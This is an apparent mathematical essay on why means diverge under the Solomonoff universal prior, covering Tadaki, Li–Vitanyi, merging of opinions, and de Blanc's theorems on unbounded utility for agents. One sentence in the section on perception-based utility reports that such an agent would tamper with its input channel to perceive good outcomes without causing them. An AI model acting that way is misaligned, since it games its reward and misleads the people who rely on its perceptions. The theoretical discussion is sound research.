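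There is also no largest exception. For every sumtest of this kind, Bauwens constructs another that reaches |x|/(log |x|)⁵ on infinitely many strings where the first stays below a constant. So no one can define a single quantity such that everything below it has a finite mean and everything else has an infinite one.

These exceptions are of little use for averaging money, time or any other amount with no upper limit. If we can eventually confirm that an outcome is worth at least a given amount, the quantity is lower semicomputable and its mean diverges.

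### Kolmogorov complexity and infinite entropy

An unbounded quantity can have an infinite mean even if it is not lower semicomputable. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is unbounded, and we can approximate it only from above, so the dominance proof doesn't apply to it directly. Tadaki shows that its mean is still infinite.

The proof uses the product K(n) × 2^(-K(n)). When we find a shorter program for n, the estimate of K(n) falls, but the product rises because the second factor grows faster than the first shrinks. If the estimate falls from 10 to 8, the product rises from about 0.010 to 0.031. The product is therefore lower semicomputable, even though K is not.

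If the products K(n) × 2^(-K(n)) had a finite sum, we could divide them by a constant to get another lower semicomputable semimeasure. By dominance, each product would then be at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)), so K would be bounded. But K is unbounded, because only finitely many objects have programs shorter than any given length. The sum is therefore infinite, and so is the mean of K, since m(n) is at least 2^(-K(n)). The same proof works for log K and for other computable functions of K that grow without limit but slowly enough for the product to keep rising.

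The entropy of m is the mean of −log m(n). It is the average log loss of someone who knows the distribution and uses it to predict the outcome. By the coding theorem, −log m(n) and K(n) differ by at most a constant, so the entropy of m is infinite too.

A simple random process shows where this entropy comes from. We choose a length L with probability m(L), then toss a fair coin L times and record the results. Most records of L tosses have no program much shorter than L bits, so their complexity is about L or more. Length is an unbounded computable quantity, so L has an infinite mean, and so does the complexity of the record. The process is lower semicomputable, so m gives each record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the process gives it.

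Leuenberger (2025), in the mailing-list post *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, asked how the prior's infinite entropy fits with the idea that it favours simple worlds. If we treat our universe as a sample from the universal prior, its expected complexity is infinite, yet the prior is supposed to explain why physical laws are simple. Leuenberger suggested that random noise within simple laws could account for the high entropy, as it does in the coin-tossing process, but doubted that this settles the matter. Aram Ebtekar replied that expected values matter only when the law of large numbers applies, as it does with many independent samples, and proposed looking instead at the probability that complexity is high.

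For any small probability, such as 1%, there is some complexity that a sample exceeds with less than that probability. An infinite mean doesn't describe a typical sample, so it doesn't refute the claim that simple worlds are probable. This point is less helpful to someone who has to rank actions by expected value, because the ranking uses the mean even when the choice is made only once.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, remarks that Kolmogorov complexity is an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. This is plausible for the paper's example prior, but Tadaki's theorem contradicts it under m. The example prior gives the hypothesis in position i on a list of programs a weight proportional to 2^(-i). The program in that position is only about log i bits long, so 2^(-i) shrinks exponentially faster than Solomonoff's weight for it.

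Tadaki also examines a family of alternatives called Tsallis entropies, which are finite when their parameter q is above 1 and infinite when it is between 0 and 1. With q = 2, the entropy is the mean of 1 − m(n) instead of the mean of a logarithm. Since 1 − m(n) always lies between 0 and 1, its mean is finite.

### Average and worst-case running time

There are finitely many inputs of a given size, so every average over them is finite. But m still pulls these averages towards the largest value. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) proves this for the running time of any algorithm that stops on every input.

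Let T(n) be the algorithm's longest running time on any input of n bits. The average running time is the sum of the running times on all n-bit inputs, each weighted by m, divided by the total probability of those inputs, aₙ. The theorem is that this average is at least T(n)/C, where C does not depend on n. The average also can't exceed T(n), so it has the same order of magnitude as T(n).

The proof constructs a distribution P that puts all the probability on the worst inputs:

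- for each length n, run the algorithm on every input of n bits and find the first one that takes time T(n);
- give that input the whole probability aₙ, and give every other input of n bits zero.

The dominance argument also works here, with a separate maximum for each input size. We can find the worst input by a finite computation and approximate aₙ from below by adding up the estimates of m, so P is lower semicomputable. Therefore m assigns the worst input a weight of at least aₙ/C. That input alone contributes at least (aₙ/C) × T(n) to the weighted sum, and dividing by aₙ gives an average of at least T(n)/C.

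Li and Vitanyi's main example is the sorting method Quicksort. On a list of n items in random order, its average running time is proportional to n log n. Its worst-case time is proportional to n², and the basic version typically reaches this on lists that are already sorted or nearly sorted. If all orders are equally likely, such lists are too rare to affect the average much. But they have short descriptions, so they have high probability under m, which makes Quicksort's average time under m proportional to n².

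The constant C can be large, depending on how many bits we need to describe the procedure that constructs P. If this takes 20 bits, C is about a million. If we ignore the constant factors in the running times, the lower limit n²/C does not exceed n log n until the list has about 26 million items. A longer description postpones the effect but does not remove it, as with the numbers 2^(2^k).

The theorem also covers memory use and the hard search problems known as NP-complete. If an algorithm could solve one of these problems in polynomial time on average under m, then P would equal NP, and polynomial-time algorithms would exist for the worst case too. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* concludes that studying average difficulty under all distributions is no different from studying the worst case, so it considers only distributions that we can compute or sample from.

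Li and Vitanyi argue that real inputs often come from simple computable distributions, that m is a good estimate of the probabilities in such a distribution, and that averages under m are therefore more meaningful than averages over equally likely inputs. The estimate is good on most inputs, in the sense that for any k, an input drawn from such a distribution P has a probability of at least 1 − 1/k of satisfying P(x) ≥ m(x)/k. But a mean can depend almost entirely on the remaining inputs. A sorted list is one of these when P makes all orders equally likely, because m gives it far more probability than P does. Someone who knows that the lists are in random order can rely on the n log n average, whatever the average is under m.

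Later work has found a counterpart with limits on computing time. It calls a decision problem easy on average if an algorithm solves it in polynomial average time for every distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports a theorem of Antunes and Fortnow from 2009, which relies on a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. A problem is easy on average exactly when some algorithm solves it on every input x in time

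2^(O(K^poly(x) − K(x) + log |x|)),

where K^poly(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x in polynomial time, and O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. If the shortest fast program is about as short as the shortest program of any kind, the running time is polynomial in the length of x. The algorithm can take much longer only on inputs whose short descriptions take a long time to unpack. Bauwens's exotic strings have a similar gap: their shortest descriptions become shorter when the machine can consult the halting problem. The 2022 survey also describes a version that needs no unproven assumption, in which a probabilistic form of time-limited complexity replaces K^poly(x) in the exponent, while K(x) stays.

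## What finite evidence changes and what it leaves divergent

The infinite averages above come from the prior, before any observations. Data eliminate every program that fails to reproduce them, but no finite amount of data can make the mean finite. Whatever the data, some programs print exactly those data and then an enormous number.

### Programs that copy the data

Suppose the data x are a series of N readings, each a whole number written in a code that marks its own end. The predicted probability that the next reading is n is M(xn)/M(x), where xn is x followed by the code for n. To find a lower limit for this probability, we can adapt a construction that Hutter uses for single symbols. Take any program p that prints x, and put three things in front of it:

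- a fixed set of instructions, c bits long;
- the shortest program for N;
- any program that outputs n and stops.

The instructions make the machine run p until N readings have appeared, and then print n instead of p's own continuation.

Every program for x has modified versions of this kind, and the additions reduce the weight of each by the same factor. When we add up the weights, M(x) cancels, which leaves

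M(xn)/M(x) ≥ 2^(-c-K(N)) × m(n).

So the predicted probability of n is at least a constant times m(n), and of the data, only the number of readings affects this constant. The mean of n is infinite under m, so it is still infinite after the data are observed. The same holds for any quantity that is lower semicomputable, never negative and unbounded. The corresponding step in de Blanc's proof for agents is that a deterministic hypothesis that fits the data never loses probability, because Bayes' rule divides its weight by a number no greater than 1.

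For fixed data x, the values M(xn) also have an upper limit, because they form a lower semicomputable semimeasure on the whole numbers and m dominates them. The predicted probability of n therefore lies between two constant multiples of m(n). The constants may be far apart, but a non-negative quantity has a finite mean after the data exactly when it had one before.

Supplying background information as more data doesn't stop the average from diverging. Suppose x begins with a manual that says the instrument's display has only three digits. A program can still print the manual, then the readings, and then the number 2^256. To exclude that outcome, we have to restrict the readings to three digits, which makes the quantity bounded.

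### An instrument that has always read 5

Suppose an instrument has given a million readings, all of them 5. A short program prints 5 forever, so we can expect M to assign a probability very close to 1 to another 5. The median of the next reading under M is then 5. But if the readings have no upper limit, its mean is still infinite.

The earlier table shows how little the million readings change this. With 100 bits of instructions, the terms for the numbers 2^(2^k) first exceeded 1 at k = 7. If the instructions for copying the data take another 100 bits, and the number one million takes 28 bits in the Elias delta code, our lower limits on the probabilities fall by a factor of 2^128. The terms then first exceed 1 at k = 8. A reading of 2^256 has a probability of at least 2^(-236), or about 9 × 10^(-72), and adds at least 2^20, or about a million, to the mean. After a trillion readings, the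 count takes 50 bits and the terms first exceed 1 at k = 9.

A cap makes the mean finite. Suppose we count every reading above the cap as equal to the cap. We can't compute the exact probability that the next reading will be something other than 5, so let us assume that this leftover probability is 10^(-8). The capped mean is highest if the whole leftover is on readings at or above the cap:

- with a cap of 10^6, the leftover can raise the mean by 0.01, from 5 to 5.01;
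- with a cap of 10^12, it can raise the mean by 10,000, from 5 to about 10,005.

In both cases, the leftover can lower the mean by at most 0.00000005, which happens if all of it is on a reading of 0. Both cases have the same evidence and the same leftover, so the difference comes entirely from the cap.

With the higher cap, the leftover would have to fall to 10^(-14) to limit the effect to 0.01, and it eventually will if the instrument keeps reading 5. The mean therefore tends to 5 as readings accumulate, whatever fixed cap we choose. But if we stop after any fixed number of readings and raise the cap instead, the mean grows without limit.

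### Why this is compatible with convergence

Solomonoff proved that M's next-symbol probabilities converge to those of a computable source. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem, known as the merging of opinions, that extends this to predictions about the entire future. They measured the gap between two sets of predictions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two sets give to any one event.

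*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem for a source P and a predictor Q. If P gives probability zero to every event that Q does, the total variation distance between their predictions tends to zero with probability 1 under P. M meets this condition for every computable source, because it gives each event at least a fixed fraction of the source's probability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* applies the theorem to normalised priors because results for semimeasures are harder to interpret.

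*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) points out that merging is stronger than next-symbol convergence. After a long run of ones, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability close to 1, but it always gives probability zero to the run continuing forever. Its total variation distance from a source that always emits 1 therefore stays at 1, the largest possible value, while M's distance from the same source tends to zero.

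Merging also limits how far averages of bounded quantities can differ. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its means under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. This is because each mean is the integral, over levels from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds that level. At each level, the two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance, so the integrals do too. For a quantity between 0 and B, the means differ by at most B times that distance.

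In the instrument example, suppose the source always gives a reading of 5. The distance for the next reading is then the leftover, 10^(-8). Multiplying it by the two caps gives limits of 0.01 and 10,000 on the difference between the means. Without a cap there is no B, so the theorem sets no limit on that difference.

M's mean can be infinite even when the source's mean is finite. Suppose each reading is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, which has a mean of 2. As data accumulate, M's probabilities for the next reading converge to the source's, but M's mean remains infinite after any finite number of readings. The remaining errors in M's probabilities are small, but they are multiplied by outcomes large enough to make the mean diverge.

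*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) stresses that the theorem does not apply when its condition on events of probability zero fails, which can happen if the source is uncomputable. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, M does not merge with a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number, even though M predicts the individual tosses well. In that case, even the averages of some bounded quantities that depend on the whole future fail to converge.

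### Raising the cap as the data accumulate

Although the leftover shrinks, no computable schedule raises the cap slowly enough to guarantee that the leftover's effect still disappears. Let B(t) be the cap after t readings, where B is computable and grows without limit. For any k, a program can find the first t at which B(t) is at least 2^(2^k), so k is enough to specify both t and a reading equal to B(t).

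By the same construction as before, the probability of this reading after t readings is at least 2^(-c-ℓ(k)), where c is the length of the combined instructions and ℓ(k) is the length of the code for k. It adds at least

2^(2^k − c − ℓ(k))

to the capped mean. This grows without limit as k increases, so the capped mean keeps returning to higher and higher values, whatever the readings are.

How soon this happens depends on the schedule. If the cap equals the number of readings so far and the instructions take 100 bits, the calculation first gives a term above 1 after 2^128 readings, far more than any instrument will produce. The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it is a weak objection to a slowly rising cap in practice.

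### Waiting for a run of ones to end

The divergence can occur even when every symbol is a single bit. Suppose the sequence has begun with n ones. The next bit is 0 or 1, so its average is bounded. But the waiting time, the number of further ones before the first 0, has no upper limit.

The run may never end, and M's probability that it continues forever tends to 1, so a waiting time is meaningful only in the cases where a 0 eventually comes. The probability of exactly k more ones and then a 0 is M(1ⁿ⁺ᵏ0)/M(1ⁿ), and M(1ⁿ⁺ᵏ0) equals m(n + k) up to a constant factor. The expected length of the run was infinite before any data, and subtracting the fixed number n from the very large lengths hardly changes them, so the sum of k × m(n + k) over all k is also infinite. Dividing this sum by the positive probability that the run ends leaves it infinite.

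The earlier source from Hutter and Muchnik's *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* has a finite mean waiting time. With its two symbols swapped, it emits a 0 at step t with probability 1/(2t³). After n ones, the probability that a 0 ever comes is about 1/(4n²), and the mean waiting time, given that a 0 comes, is about n steps. For n = 1,000, these values are about 1 in 4 million and 1,000 steps.

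M's predictions converge to this source's on the endless run of ones. The merging theorem allows exceptions, but their total probability under the source is zero, and this run has probability 0.45, so it isn't one of them. Yet M's mean waiting time, given that the run ends, is infinite at every stage.

Given that the run ends, the median waiting time under the source is about 0.41n, or roughly 410 more ones after the first 1,000. Under M the median is also finite, but it exceeds 2^n for infinitely many n. If it did so for only finitely many n, then from some point on, each wait of 2^n more ones would at least halve the remaining probability of an ending. This would give a computable upper bound on the probability of very late endings that shrinks to zero. No such bound exists, because some huge numbers have short programs.

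Even when the predictor's probabilities merge with the source's, its median conditional on the run ending need not approach the source's median if that condition becomes ever less probable. Merging limits only the differences between probabilities, and conditioning divides by the probability that the run ends, which tends to zero.

### Summaries that remain usable

The probability of an event is always between 0 and 1, so the size of the outcomes can't make it diverge. For the instrument, the event could be that the next reading exceeds 10, that one of the next thousand does, or that any future reading ever does. If the source is computable, M's probabilities for all three events converge to the source's.

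Medians and other quantiles depend only on such probabilities. With a leftover probability of 10^(-8), the median reading is 5, and so is the 99.9999th percentile. A percentile extreme enough to fall within the leftover could be enormous.

Quantiles can also be unstable where the source's distribution has a gap. If each reading is 0 or 10 with probability exactly one half, even a tiny error in the probabilities can switch the median from one to the other. The 40th and 60th percentiles still settle, at 0 and 10 respectively.

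If a share ε of the probability is missing, the way we assign it can change an event's probability by at most ε and the mean of a quantity between 0 and B by at most εB.

Averages of bounded quantities include the capped mean and the mean of a score such as n/(n + 5). A reading of 5 scores one half and every reading scores less than 1, so a leftover probability of 10^(-8) can move the mean score by at most 5 × 10^(-9). Using a logarithmic scale does not make the mean finite, because even log log n has an infinite mean.

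A trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest 1% of the probability before averaging, is also finite, and for the instrument it is exactly 5. It is useful for estimating a typical reading, but not for an insurer who has to pay one dollar per unit of the next reading, because trimming leaves out the payouts that could bankrupt the company.

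## De Blanc's theorems for agents in an unknown computable environment

An agent that maximises expected utility can't replace an infinite mean with a median, because it chooses actions by comparing means. In 2007, de Blanc proved that the expected utilities fail to converge if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded and its prior gives every computable environment a weight above some positive computable lower bound. He extended the result to repeated interaction in 2009. Both theorems also apply to priors whose weights shrink much faster than Solomonoff's.

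### A single choice

In the 2007 model, the environment is a function that maps each whole-number input to a whole-number output. The agent acts by choosing an input. It knows the outputs for the finitely many inputs it has tried, and it is now considering an untried input k.

The agent's hypotheses include every function that agrees with the known outputs and that some program can compute for all inputs. For example, if inputs 1 and 2 both gave 5, one hypothesis is that every input gives 5. Another is that every input above 2 gives 2^256. The expected utility of k is

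the sum over all hypotheses f of p(f) × U(f(k)),

where p(f) is the probability of f and U is the utility function.

De Blanc requires the hypotheses' probabilities to have a positive computable lower bound, but the probabilities themselves need not be computable. If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there must be a computable function b that returns a fraction b(n) for every program n. When program n computes one of the hypotheses, b(n) must be positive and no larger than that hypothesis's probability.

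Solomonoff's weights meet this condition. Although 2^(-K(n)) is not computable, n has a description of about log n + 2 log log n bits, so 2^(-K(n)) is always greater than some fixed positive multiple of 1/n².

There must also be an unbounded computable function V such that |V(y)| ≤ |U(y)| for every y, where U is the utility function. If U is itself computable and unbounded, V can be U.

Under these assumptions, the sum for k does not converge. The paper's abstract states this for any input, but the proof covers only inputs the agent has not tried. If all the agent's hypotheses fit the data, they agree about the inputs it has tried, so the expected utility of repeating one of those inputs is the utility of its known output.

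### The Busy Beaver argument

The proof relies on hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of programs 1 to n produces on input k, ignoring programs that never stop. B resembles Tibor Radó's Busy Beaver numbers of 1962, which are the highest scores that machines of each size can reach before stopping.

For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. To prove this, suppose that B exceeds some computable f only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to f then gives a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program that uses its own number. Let program e output F(e) on every input. Since e is one of the programs from 1 to e, B(e) is at least F(e), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

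Next, we turn each program n into a candidate hypothesis, G(n), which works as follows:

- on an input the agent has tried, return the known output;
- on any other input, run program n on k and, if it stops with output N, return the first y for which V(y) has size at least N.

If program n stops on k, the search for y always succeeds, because V is unbounded. G(n) then gives an output for every input and fits the data, so it is one of the agent's hypotheses. Its utility at k has size at least N.

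Let q(n) be the largest of 1/b(G(1)), …, 1/b(G(n)), rounded up. If q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, some program u ≤ n outputs B(n). The hypothesis G(u) has probability at least 1/q(n) and utility of size at least B(n), so its term in the expected utility has size at least 1.

B grows without limit and each hypothesis has only one utility at k, so these terms come from infinitely many different hypotheses. A sum with infinitely many terms of size at least 1 can't converge, whatever order the terms are added in. De Blanc calls all such sums undefined, even when no term is negative and the sum grows to positive infinity.

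### A division by zero, and its repair

The formula for q divides by b(G(y)) for every program y up to n, but b is only required to be positive for programs that compute a hypothesis. If program y never stops on k, G(y) never stops on untried inputs and is not a hypothesis, so b(G(y)) may be zero. If it is, q is undefined from y onwards, and the proof can't compare it with B. We can't fix this by listing only the programs that stop, because of the halting problem.

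Instead, we can skip every program y for which b(G(y)) is zero or negative. This check is computable because b returns exact fractions. If program y stops on k, G(y) is a hypothesis and b(G(y)) is positive, so we never skip y. In particular, we never skip the program that outputs B(n). The corrected q is computable, and the rest of the proof works as before.

The table shows this for five invented programs, with utility equal to the output.

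| Program n | Output on k | b(G(n)) | B(n) | Corrected q(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | never stops | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 1/16 | 40 | 16 |
| 4 | never stops | 1/100 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 900 | 1/64 | 900 | 100 |

The original formula fails at program 2, where it divides 1 by 0. With program 2 left out, q(3) is 16 and B(3) is 40, so G(3) adds at least 40 × 1/16 = 2.5 to the expected utility. Program 4 never stops either, but we don't need to know that, because its positive bound only raises q to 100. At n = 5, B is greater than q again, and G(5) adds at least 900/64, or about 14.

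We can also avoid the problem by using the recursion theorem directly. For each whole number j, we write a program that returns the known outputs on inputs already tried. On any other input, it computes the lower bound b for its own number. If b is zero or negative, it returns 0. Otherwise, it returns an output whose utility has size at least j + 1/b. This program stops on every input, so it is a hypothesis, which means b must be positive. Its term therefore has size at least 1, and different values of j give infinitely many different hypotheses.

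### How much the lower bound assumes

The earlier dominance proof applies only to priors that dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but De Blanc's proof works for any computable lower bound on the prior's weights, however quickly the bound shrinks. For example, his 2009 paper describes a prior that gives the program in position i a weight proportional to 2^(-i). If the list puts shorter programs first, a program of 111 bits comes before position 2^112, so its weight is at least 2^(-2^112). With 100 bits of instructions, the terms for the numbers 2^(2^k) first exceeded 1 at k = 7 under Solomonoff's weights. Under the 2009 paper's weights, they first exceed 1 at about k = 112 and still grow without limit.

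A commenter on Goetz's 2011 forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* thinks the theorem is easy to oversell. The lower bound has to give a number for every program, even when we don't know whether the program computes a hypothesis. Another commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's weight by its utility, which would make the sum converge. Suppose the program in position i gets a weight proportional to 2^(-i)/(1 + |U(f(k))|), where f is the function it computes. Every hypothesis then has positive probability, and each term is at most a constant times 2^(-i), so the expected utility is finite.

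The theorem does not apply to this prior because finding a program's weight requires running it on k, and the program may never stop. The proof does need the assumption raised in the objection, but Solomonoff induction satisfies it because a program's weight there depends on its length, which we can read off without running the program.

### Goetz's proposed counterexample

Goetz tried to construct an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. In the post's example, the hypotheses are the functions

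fᵢ(k) = (2 × (1 − 1/2^k))^i, for i = 1, 2, 3, …,

and fᵢ has a probability of 3/4^i. These probabilities sum to 1. Utility equals the output, which is always below 2^i, so the expected utility of any input is at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3. Some of the outputs are not whole numbers, as the model requires, but rounding them down fixes this.

Goetz's mistake is to leave out some hypotheses. De Blanc defines the hypotheses as all the computable functions that fit the data. A reply in the discussion described one that Goetz had omitted, which agrees with f₄ on every input the agent has tried and gives different outputs elsewhere. Data from the tried inputs cannot distinguish the two functions, so the theorem requires both to have positive probability, as Goetz accepted.

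Moving even a millionth of the probability to the omitted functions would stop the sum from converging, provided that the new prior has a positive computable lower bound. One comment in the discussion points out that we could keep the utility function by giving zero probability to arbitrary hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics always hold except on 21 October 2011. This would work, but it would shrink the class of hypotheses.

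### Repeated interaction

In the 2007 model, an agent can avoid the problem by repeating an input it has tried. This does not work in the 2009 model, where the agent and the environment take turns and each perception can depend on all the actions so far. The same action may therefore have a different result the second time.

A policy is a rule that chooses each action from the history of actions and perceptions. A policy and a deterministic environment produce an infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function assigns a number to the whole sequence. The agent compares policies by their expected utility given what it has already seen.

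No program can read an entire infinite sequence, so de Blanc defines "unbounded" using finite opening segments. A utility function is computably unbounded from above if a program can confirm, for some opening segments, a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and these bounds can be arbitrarily large. The definition applies only to sequences that begin with the agent's past perceptions.

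For example, suppose the perceptions are rewards, which can be any whole number from 0 up. Utility is the sum of the first ten rewards, with the reward at step t divided by 2^t. A first reward of 2^257 guarantees a utility of at least 2^256. This utility is unbounded despite the discounting, because a single reward can be as large as we like. If no reward could exceed 1, the utility would be below 1 and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also stops applying after ten steps, when the agent knows its utility exactly.

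A program searches for sequences with large utilities by testing all opening segments in parallel, since some tests may never finish. When it confirms that a segment has enough utility, it makes an environment that prints the segment and then repeats one symbol forever. The Busy Beaver argument then gives infinitely many such environments, each contributing a term of at least 1 to the expected utility. The 2009 proof also divides by lower bounds that may be zero, and the same repair works.

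These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same terms whatever policy the agent follows. Therefore, if utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either positive infinity or undefined. The 2007 theorem did not distinguish between these two cases. If utility also has a lower bound, the negative terms have a finite total and the expected utility is positive infinity. Without a lower bound, the negative terms may add up to negative infinity, which would make the expected utility undefined.

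If utility is computably unbounded from below, applying the theorem to −U shows that the expected utility is negative infinity or undefined. If it is computably unbounded in both directions, both results apply, so the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc concludes that an agent with a Solomonoff-like prior and such a utility function can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

### Utility that depends only on perceptions

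De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* adds the practical objection that such an agent would tamper with its input channel if it could, to perceive good things without making them happen.

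The proof needs this assumption to turn a sequence of symbols into a guaranteed amount of utility. If an agent cares about how many people live happily, a screen that displays 2^256 guarantees nothing about that number. De Blanc therefore says his main result does not apply to utility functions that depend on something other than perceptions. Whether their expectations converge depends on the function, and he thinks the argument might extend to some of them.

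In the discussion of Goetz's post, one participant argued that the distinction makes no difference. An agent learns about the world only through its perceptions, so we could replace the utility of a world with its expected utility given everything the agent perceives. But this expected utility might be bounded or uncomputable even if the original utility is unbounded and computable, and then the theorem doesn't apply. The expected utility might also have no finite value, because worlds that look the same to the agent forever can contain any number of people it never sees.

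*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an informal draft, uses such worlds to extend the result. It describes a program that contains all the agent's past observations as a literal list, so it fits the data perfectly. After printing them, the program simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times. The function f grows extremely fast, and f(3) is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with more than 7 trillion threes. The program's length is only a large constant plus the bits needed to specify m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, then as m increases, utility grows much faster than the program's weight shrinks.

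The draft gives these programs weights proportional to 1/m, which can't be right for every m, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Solomonoff's 1960 weights had the same problem. A code for m that marks its own end takes about 2 log log m more bits, which reduces the weights to roughly 1/(m × (log m)²). This reduction is far too small to offset f(m).

The draft's philosophical assumptions are more doubtful. It assumes that the universe runs on a Turing machine, that simulated lives count as real, and that identical copies of a life each add the same amount of utility. It suggests avoiding the last assumption by searching for worlds with provably high utility, but points out that the search might simulate lives, including miserable ones.

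The expected positive contribution is infinite even under the weaker condition that a program can take any number m and construct a hypothesis that fits the data and has a utility of at least m. The agent need not be able to perceive that utility. So someone who cares about the world itself avoids the divergence only if utility is bounded, if no program can construct such hypotheses, or if the prior gives them less weight than a prior based on length alone would.

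### Kolmogorov complexity as a utility function

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the result, including a smaller class of hypotheses, a bounded utility function, and an uncomputable utility function. In his example of an uncomputable function, the utility of a perception sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, which for an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints all of it. He says that this utility is unbounded but that the expected utility of any policy is finite.

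His theorem does not apply to this utility, because no program can confirm arbitrarily high complexity. If one could, another program could take a number m, find an opening segment whose continuations all have a confirmed complexity above m, and print that segment followed by endless zeros. This second program needs about log m + 2 log log m bits, plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large. The printed sequence's complexity would then be both above and below m.

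The theorem therefore leaves open whether the expectation is finite, and the answer depends on the prior. De Blanc's example prior gives the environment in position i a weight of 2^(-i). A program that prints the perceptions a computable policy receives in that environment needs only the policy, the number i and some fixed instructions, so their complexity is at most log i + 2 log log i, plus a constant. Under this prior, the mean of log i is about 0.73 bits and the other terms also have finite means, so the expected complexity is finite, as de Blanc says.

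This requires the policy to be computable. If a policy's actions follow an uncomputable sequence, an environment that repeats each action back to the agent produces perceptions that no program can print. That environment has positive probability, so the expected complexity is infinite.

Under Solomonoff's weights, the expected complexity is infinite for every policy. For each n, some environment prints n and then endless zeros, whatever the agent does. Its weight is at least a constant times 2^(-K(n)), and the complexity of its output is at least K(n) minus a constant. The expected complexity is therefore at least a fixed positive multiple of the sum of K(n) × 2^(-K(n)), minus a finite correction, and Tadaki proves that this sum is infinite.

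The expected complexity is still infinite after the agent has seen evidence. Tadaki's theorem also holds if we restrict the sum to any infinite set of strings that a program can list, and *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008) states the corresponding result for entropy. The strings that begin with the agent's past perceptions form such a set.

The two priors differ because they give long programs such different weights. If the list puts shorter programs first, the programs of 10 bits or more start at position 1,024. With weights of 2^(-i), their total weight is 2^(-1023), or about 10^(-308). Solomonoff's weights give long programs enough probability to make the mean complexity infinite, as in the earlier coin-tossing process.

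Both priors satisfy all the assumptions of the 2009 theorem, but de Blanc's example works only for the one unlike Solomonoff's. His more general suggestion still holds, because an agent could use the unbounded sumtest of Bauwens and Terwijn as its utility function. The sumtest has a finite mean under m, although no program can confirm its high values.

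## Which other priors give finite averages

Most quantities that people want to average are computable, so an uncomputable utility function is of little use. If the quantity is computable and unbounded, a finite average requires a prior other than Solomonoff's.

A new prior can make the means of particular quantities finite, but no prior that gives positive probability to infinitely many whole numbers makes every mean finite. Let P be such a prior, and let f(n) be 1/P(n) when P(n) is positive and 0 otherwise. Each number with positive probability adds P(n) × 1/P(n) = 1 to the mean of f, so the mean is infinite. The St Petersburg game is the case where the probabilities are 2^(-k). If we can compute P exactly, we can also compute f, so even a prior with an extremely thin tail gives some computable quantity an infinite mean.

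### Computable priors

Unlike m, every computable distribution gives some unbounded computable quantity a finite mean, and we can construct such a quantity from the distribution's tail.

If P is a computable distribution on the whole numbers, with probabilities that sum to 1, then some computable function with no upper limit has a finite mean under P. To construct one, define the tail at n as the probability of drawing n or more. The tail is computable because it equals 1 minus the probabilities of all the smaller numbers. A program can therefore search for a number n₁ where the tail is below 1/2, then a larger number n₂ where it is below 1/4, and so on. Let f(n) count how many of the numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … are at most n. This function is computable and has no upper limit. The probability that f is at least i is the tail at nᵢ, which is below 2^(-i). The mean of f is the sum of these probabilities,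 so it is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

For example, under Laplace's rule, the probability of n or more ones before the first 0 is 1/(n + 1), so we can choose nᵢ = 2^i. Then f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, and its mean is about 0.76. Bauwens and Terwijn built their sumtest for m in a similar way, but no program can compute the tails of m, so their function is not computable.

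A finite mean also stays finite after conditioning on a finite amount of data. Suppose f is never negative and has mean A, and the data x had prior probability P(x). Conditioning on x removes the outcomes that don't fit and divides the remaining probabilities by P(x), so the new mean is at most A/P(x). This bound may be very large, for example 2^100 when A is 1 and P(x) is 2^(-100).

If a prior gives a finite mean to even one unbounded, nonnegative, lower semicomputable quantity, it is not dominant, because it fails to dominate the computable St Petersburg game designed for that quantity. This is true whether or not the prior is computable.

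By Putnam's argument, no computable prior dominates every computable source, so a computable prior is not guaranteed to learn them all. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, asks more generally when one class of measures or semimeasures contains a member that dominates another class. He considers seven classes, which give 49 cases, and reduces these to four basic ones. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the dominating member is essentially M in two of these cases and does not exist in the other two.

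### The speed prior

One computable alternative penalises programs for running slowly. Schmidhuber (2002) objects in *The Speed Prior* that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* proposes that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

The definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as many steps. For instance, a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps first finishes in phase 20. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and the prior gives results from the later phase half as much weight.

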